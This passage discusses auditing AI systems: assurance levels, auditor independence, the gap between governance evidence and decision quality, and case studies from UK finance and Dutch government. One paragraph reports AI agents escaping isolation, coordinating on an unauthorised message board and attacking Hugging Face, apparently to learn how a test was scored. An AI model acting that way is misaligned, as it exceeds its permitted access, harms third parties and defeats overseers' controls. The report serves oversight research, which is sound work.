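Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit of a frontier developer deserves. At higher levels, auditors see more and rely less on what the company tells them.

| Level | Time and access | Conclusion it could support | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; outputs from several versions and some internal information | Tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
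| AAL-2 | Months; deeper system access, internal records and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule | Problems outside the areas sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access, including model internals, with continuous monitoring | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
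| AAL-4 | Continuous; hardware checks, surprise inspections and several independent teams | The company complies, even allowing for attempts to evade the checks | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither of the top two levels was feasible when they wrote in January 2026. They concede that some professions would not call an AAL-1 review an audit, and they call their cost estimates very uncertain. Several authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and could gain business from such audits, so the amount of auditing they recommend should be treated with some caution. Their list of what each level could miss is still useful to any buyer. For instance, a three-week test and a three-year engagement could both satisfy the Accord, and the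 public could not tell which a company had bought if it announced only that it had hired an auditor.

An auditor's access limits what the auditor can find. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. An auditor who could only send new questions to the model could not have found any of this.

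METR was more tentative about why the attack happened. It seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the test was scored. Records of what agents wrote and did can show who took part and in what order, but they are weaker evidence of motive because a model's stated reasoning may leave out what caused its behaviour.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors who want to be rehired a reason to be lenient. An Illinois law tries to limit this problem. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which describes the bill before it became law, the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result.

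Brundage and colleagues support such rules but consider them insufficient, because an auditor may still expect to lose future work or access to the next model if it writes a harsh report. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits.

There are reasons to let companies choose their auditors. A developer has to trust the auditor with its most valuable secrets, and it may know better than an official which specialists understand its systems. Strict independence rules could also leave very few auditors to hire. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An audit firm that worked only for the Accord's six signatories and charged them equal fees would get 16.7% of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need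 a higher limit, or that audit firms could take on other kinds of client.

Someone else could pay for audits. The options they list include insurers, an industry levy, a fund run by a regulator, and businesses that buy AI for high-stakes uses. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is little evidence on how well each works.

Some of the best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013. Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned environmental auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool, and had their readings checked afterward. Under the usual system, auditors had often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. The new arrangement made their reports more accurate, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't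 show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. Chimney emissions are also easier to recheck than an auditor's opinion about a language model.

Insurers have a financial reason to want accurate assessments, but mainly of the losses they cover. An insurer covering the lender against bad loans would want an auditor to find those loans, but would have little interest in applicants the lender had wrongly refused.

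A government could choose the auditors or do the audits itself. This would remove the dependence on the company's money but might introduce political pressure. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the US government's AI standards center, an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The article raised concerns about the center's independence but did not show that anyone had changed a test result. Even so, developers and the public might reasonably wonder whether the center would publish a finding that embarrassed the White House.

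### Liability and publication

An auditor who could be sued for careless work has good reason to be thorough. But the damage from a frontier model could far exceed what any audit firm owns, so the threat of unlimited claims might drive away the small, specialised groups that are best at this work. Brundage and colleagues propose limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They also suggest that lead auditors sign their findings personally, a practice that seems to have improved the quality of financial audits.

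A legal defence for companies that have passed an audit would encourage more of them to hire auditors, but it would also make a lenient auditor more valuable. If a court takes an audit into account, it should first check what the audit covered. The vendor's SOC 2 report would be relevant to a claim about stolen data, but it would be of almost no use in defending the decision to refuse the woman with two jobs.

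Publishing audit reports involves a similar trade-off. Outsiders can't judge an audit they never see, and a company that keeps its reports private can choose to mention only the favorable ones. But a full report on a frontier model might help attackers or reveal the auditor's test questions, which the company could then train its next model to answer. Brundage and colleagues also worry that fear of bad publicity could lead companies to hide problems and auditors to soften their conclusions.

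Illinois requires developers to publish a "high-level summary" within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. To be useful, the summary would have to include the model versions, the dates, the access the auditor had and any request the company refused, as well as the verdict. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds information without good reason, much as financial auditors qualify their opinion when they can't get enough evidence.

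An auditor can also check what the company has left out. METR once compared the public version of a developer's safety document with the unredacted original and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

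## Why sound governance can coexist with bad decisions

When the lender refused the woman with two jobs, it had a credit policy, a rule for doubtful applications and an underwriter who signed off her file. An auditor could have confirmed all three without noticing that the decision was wrong. The statement "the lender controls its AI system" combines several claims, and each can be false even when the ones before it are true.

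### A chain of five claims

| Claim | Evidence needed | How it can fail at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A policy exists | The approved text, its date, its owner and the systems it covers | The policy covers "scoring models", and nobody counts the new language model as one |
| 2. A control would carry out the policy | A walk through the design with awkward cases | The policy says staff must resolve doubts about income, but the routing rule reacts only to conflicting figures, so a missing job goes unnoticed |
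| 3. Staff or software performed the control | Logs and files from the whole period | The December update renames a data field and the routing rule stops firing |
| 4. The control catches errors | Known errors sent through it, or a blind review of decisions that passed it | Underwriters sign off every referred file but miss 20 of 50 seeded errors |
| 5. Decisions meet the criterion | A random sample of decisions, judged against a written standard | Underwriters catch nearly every error they see, but 100,000 automated decisions never reach them |

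Evidence for the first three claims gives governance assurance. The fourth and fifth need behavioural evidence.

In the case of the woman who was refused, the right fix depends on which claim in the chain failed. The log records that an underwriter agreed with the system. If the underwriter never opened the bank statements, no real review took place and the third claim failed. The lender might then need more underwriters or a lighter workload for each one. If the underwriter read everything and still agreed, the fourth claim failed, and the lender should look at how the screen presents the recommendation.

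Even strong evidence for the fourth claim doesn't establish the fifth. Suppose underwriters review all 20,000 referred files, catch 90% of the system's wrong recommendations and make no mistakes of their own. If the system is wrong in 2% of the files, 40 wrong decisions get through, compared with 600 if it is wrong in 30%. An auditor who tested only the review would report the same 90% catch rate in both cases.

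A lender can also satisfy all five claims and still treat people badly. If its written policy counts a career break as unstable income, a decision that penalises an applicant for one meets the criterion. The auditor can question the policy, but that is a separate finding from whether staff followed it.

Good decisions also do not prove that the controls work. A lender with no working controls might make very few mistakes in a year when few difficult applications arrive. An auditor who saw only that year's low error rate would have little basis for predicting the next year's.

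### What British firms report about their controls

British financial firms report plenty of evidence for the early claims. The Bank of England and the FCA asked about governance in their fourth AI survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, published on 26 October 2026. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI, up from 75% in the 2024 survey.

Legal 500 says that most of the detailed findings come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. It warns that the mix of respondents and the scope of the questions have changed since 2024, so some of the apparent growth may come from asking different firms. The results describe the firms that took part and can't be projected onto the whole sector as an auditor would project results from a random sample.

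According to Lewis Silkin, 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, and 84% had a central governance or model-risk forum. Firms widely reported human approval, reviews before deployment and checks on vendors. Ongoing monitoring, periodic review and tests for leaks of confidential data were significantly less common. A firm with that pattern of controls could have examined the lender's original system carefully but missed the fault introduced by the December update.

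Far fewer firms had a deep technical understanding of the systems they bought than of those they built in-house, and most relied on vendors' assurances and contracts instead. A contract may entitle a lender to compensation if the system fails, but it is poor evidence that the system works on the lender's applicants.

Percentages of firms can also hide where the risk lies. The ten respondents with the most AI accounted for 43% of all reported systems and 62% of high-materiality systems, so a gap at one of them could affect more important decisions than gaps at dozens of small firms. All these figures are also self-reported.

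### The FCA's examples of good and poor practice

A week before the survey came out, the FCA published 20 short case studies drawn from supervision, talks with industry and its AI Lab, where firms try out systems with the regulator. It had promised them in March, after a recommendation by the House of Commons Treasury Committee. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer notes that they apply to bought and embedded tools as well as those a firm builds, including tools that only support staff decisions.

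National Law Review reports that some firms deployed AI tools before deciding who was responsible for them. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate a problem or challenge a decision. Others had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in the documents an auditor would need.

Other firms' controls may not have caught much. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that manual review can become a box-ticking exercise and can create false comfort while faults in the model remain. According to Mondaq, the FCA thinks a firm that depends on people stepping in to prevent bad outcomes should consider changing the model or how it is used. The FCA also expects compliance, risk and internal audit to have the expertise to challenge AI and the authority to intervene.

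The examples closest to the fifth claim concern customers. Some firms assumed that their AI-generated text was clear without testing whether different groups of consumers understood it. One firm used AI to improve its replies to complaints and tested the new wording before deployment on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer. Another firm, described by The Paypers, set up an independent ethics panel to review proposed uses of AI.

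The FCA counts both the consumer test and the panel as good practice. The panel is evidence that someone outside the project considered each proposal, while the consumer test shows how people responded to the text. However, a clear reply can still reject a valid complaint.

The case studies can't show how common these failures are, because the FCA chose them to illustrate its points and describes them as non-exhaustive. But they make it hard to treat the survey's 94% as a measure of how well firms control AI, since a firm can write a policy after its system is already in use.

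### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took many more precautions than the firms the FCA criticised. The city's caseworkers decide which welfare applications look doubtful enough to pass to investigators, and Smart Check was a model meant to help them choose. The model would not refuse anyone a benefit, but an innocent applicant can find an investigation intrusive and frightening.

Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The national tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents, many from migrant families, of childcare-benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

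*Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes what Amsterdam did. It came from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, along with data on how it had treated applicants, so their account doesn't rely only on official descriptions.

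The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose score can be broken down into the contribution of each input. The model used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and history of benefits. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them. They consulted outside academics and the Participation Council, a group that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, and the council objected to the project.

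The team trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then tested it for bias. The most important errors were wrong flags, which would send people to investigators without good reason. The first version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch applicants, even though nationality was not an input. The team then reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others in training, and the gap became smaller.

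In 2023 the city tried the corrected model on real applications. This time the model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. It also flagged more applications than the city had wanted and was no better than caseworkers at finding those that deserved investigation. The city ended the project.

The training data may partly explain the change, because they came from people the city had already investigated, who may have differed from ordinary new applicants. Chance may also have contributed, because a comparison of wrong flags can depend on a few people in each group. The correction worked on old cases but did not make the model fair in use.

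An auditor who visited just before the pilot would have correctly found a documented purpose, an explainable model, outside consultation, and a bias test that had led to a repair. A reader of the auditor's report could easily have concluded that Smart Check was fair, but evidence on whether it was fair did not exist until the model processed live applications.

Supporters of governance can also cite this case. The city had decided to run a pilot before relying on the model, it measured wrong flags by group, and someone had the authority to stop. These arrangements led to a test that provided information the documents could not. Without them, Smart Check might have gone into general use with nobody counting its mistakes.

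### Nine Dutch government algorithms

In the year before the pilot, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined algorithms already in use. The Court checks the work of central government and reports to parliament. In 2021 it published a framework of questions for auditing algorithms, covering governance and accountability, the model and its data, privacy, and general IT controls such as who can change the software. All four areas include ethical questions.

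In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms Used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Court checked each organisation's practices against basic requirements taken from the framework. The nine algorithms ranged from simple automated rules to more complex models, and the organisations using them included the police and agencies that pay benefits.

Three algorithms met all the requirements and six did not. The failures exposed the government to risks including poor control over an algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system they used to predict where and when crimes were likely. The National Office for Identity Data had outsourced an algorithm that assesses passport photographs but lacked adequate agreements about who was responsible for what.

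An auditor can establish from contracts and interviews that nobody assigned a responsibility. The auditor can also test directly for unauthorised access by comparing the accounts that can open a system with the list of people who should have access. Neither check shows how often an algorithm gets a person's case wrong.

The same limit applies to the finding about the police. It showed that a check was missing, which is serious for a system that helps decide where officers go, but it did not show that the predictions were biased. Testing for bias would have required comparing predictions across neighbourhoods with a measure of crime that did not depend on where police already patrolled. Recorded arrests would not be suitable, since officers make more arrests where they spend more time.

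Three of the nine algorithms met the requirements, but that count doesn't measure how many made good decisions. An algorithm that met the requirements could still have a high error rate that its owner had measured and accepted, and one that didn't could be accurate but poorly protected against intruders.

The Court followed this with a much wider and shallower review, *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024). It asked 70 organisations what AI they were using or trying out, and they reported 433 systems. Only about 5% of those systems appeared in the government's public algorithm register, and the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half. These answers were self-reported, so they can't replace an examination like the one in 2022, but they showed parliament how incomplete the register was, which a close study of nine algorithms could not have done.

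### Can an audit of governance be enough?

That difference in coverage is the most practical reason to audit governance. If the lender grew to 40 AI systems, reading 600 decisions from each, at half an hour a file, would take 12,000 hours, a year's work for more than six people. In a few weeks, and without reading any credit files, an auditor could examine the one procedure the lender uses to update all 40 systems. If that procedure allows untested changes, every system is at risk.

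Governance audits can also find the causes of bad decisions. A sample of December refusals would show that the lender was making mistakes with applicants who had two jobs. An auditor who examined how the update was approved might find that nobody had compared the new inputs with the application forms. Correcting the refusals would help those applicants, but the lender has to repair its approval process to protect the people affected by the next update.

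Someone also has to be responsible for the repair. If the credit department and the vendor each believe that the other tests the data feed, an error rate will not show whose job it is. An auditor who reads the contract and the job descriptions can show the board that nobody has been assigned the task.

Auditors can also review a system that doesn't exist yet. While the lender is still choosing a vendor, it has no decisions to sample, but the auditor can check whether the draft contract secures access to logs, whether the planned controls would leave evidence, and whether anyone has set a maximum error rate. These things are usually cheaper to change before launch.

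These reasons support ICAEW's advice to concentrate on governance. But a risk that arises from governance may be visible only in the data and decisions, as the missing second job was.

The sceptics' case is older than AI. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power described how auditors of complex organisations come to examine internal control systems instead of the work those systems are supposed to control. This is easier for the auditor and for the organisation, which learns to produce the documents auditors request. A lender could therefore improve its audit results every year without making better decisions.

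Organisations with good governance seem likely to make fewer errors on average, but an auditor would need to know how strong the relationship is before relying on it. That would require measuring governance and decision errors separately at many organisations and seeing how closely they matched. The Dutch count and the British percentages don't provide that comparison. Even if the average relationship were strong, individual organisations could be exceptions, and this lender's board wants to know about its own organisation.

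Governance is also difficult to treat as a substitute for testing decisions because many of the controls an auditor would examine are themselves tests of outputs, such as validation, monitoring and bias checks. If the lender has done these tests well, the auditor can use the results after recalculating some of them. If it hasn't, good governance in other respects cannot replace them. The argument for relying on governance is therefore strongest where somebody has already tested the decisions.

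*Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) proposes combining the approaches. It distinguishes governance audits of the companies that provide models, audits of the models before release, and audits of the applications built on them. The results of each are meant to inform the others. For example, a governance audit might reveal that the lender never tested its system on people with several employers, and the application audit would then include such people.

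This is more convincing than either extreme, but it leaves open how an auditor should divide limited time. At a lender with 40 systems, an auditor could reasonably examine the governance of all 40 and sample decisions from those that can refuse someone a loan, close an account or do comparable harm. The auditor should read more files where governance is poor, but still read some where it is good, because Amsterdam's controls were good and its model still failed. The auditor should also sample a few of the systems rated as low risk, since the rating might be wrong.

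### Wording an opinion

Whichever work the auditor does, the opinion should stop at the link in the chain that the evidence reaches. Here is a weak opinion on the lender:

> The lender has a robust framework for its AI credit system. Human oversight is effective, and we found no evidence of unfair decisions.

If the auditor had read policies and interviewed managers, the first sentence might be defensible, though "robust" has no agreed meaning. The second sentence goes beyond the evidence in two ways. The auditor knows only the third claim, that underwriters signed off the files, but has reported the fourth. The auditor also reports "no evidence of unfair decisions", which is literally true even if the auditor never looked at a decision, but most readers will assume that someone did.

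The same work could support this opinion:

> From 1 January to 31 December, the lender had an approved policy that required an underwriter to review every referred credit decision. The decision log contains an underwriter's approval for all 20,000 referred decisions. We did not test whether underwriters noticed wrong recommendations or whether the final decisions were right, so this opinion gives no assurance on either point.

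It is less comforting but much more useful to a board deciding what to check next. The second sentence is also limited to what the log records, because the log may be incomplete.

An auditor who has sampled decisions can say more. With the earlier results, and a limit of 3% set by the board in advance, a sound version might read:

> We randomly selected 300 automated decisions and 300 decisions referred to an underwriter from the lender's 120,000 credit decisions for the year. Reviewers compared each decision with the written credit policy and the applicant's own documents. We estimate that 1.8% of the year's decisions were wrong, with an upper limit of 3.2% at 95% confidence. The board's limit was 3%, so we cannot conclude that the lender met it. The estimated error rate was 1% for automated decisions and 6% for referred ones. Only 50 of the 600 decisions came from the system version installed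 on 1 December, too few for a separate conclusion about that version. We did not adjust our figures for errors that reviewers missed.

A manager might ask the auditor to drop the upper limit and report that the error rate was "within the 3% limit". The sample can't support that claim, and the uncertainty belongs in the conclusion, not in an appendix.

Limited assurance reports need particularly careful wording because the value of an external auditor's statement that "nothing has come to our attention" depends on where the auditor looked. ISAE 3000 therefore requires the report to include a summary of the work performed. Readers can learn from "We interviewed six managers and read the validation report" that the auditor examined no credit files, but they can't learn this from "We performed such procedures as we considered necessary."

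If the lender withholds evidence, the auditor should not report the gap as a clean result. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor can qualify the conclusion by stating a specific exception, or decline to give one if the missing evidence could affect the whole conclusion. For example, if the vendor refuses to release December's raw outputs, the auditor might still give a conclusion for January to November and state that there is none for December.

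Many internal audit departments grade their reports with a colour or a word such as "satisfactory", and busy directors may read little else, so they can miss the limits stated in a carefully worded opinion. A green grade on the governance-only opinion would invite the same mistake as the weak version. The lender could grade controls and decisions separately, and mark decisions "not tested" until somebody has read the files.
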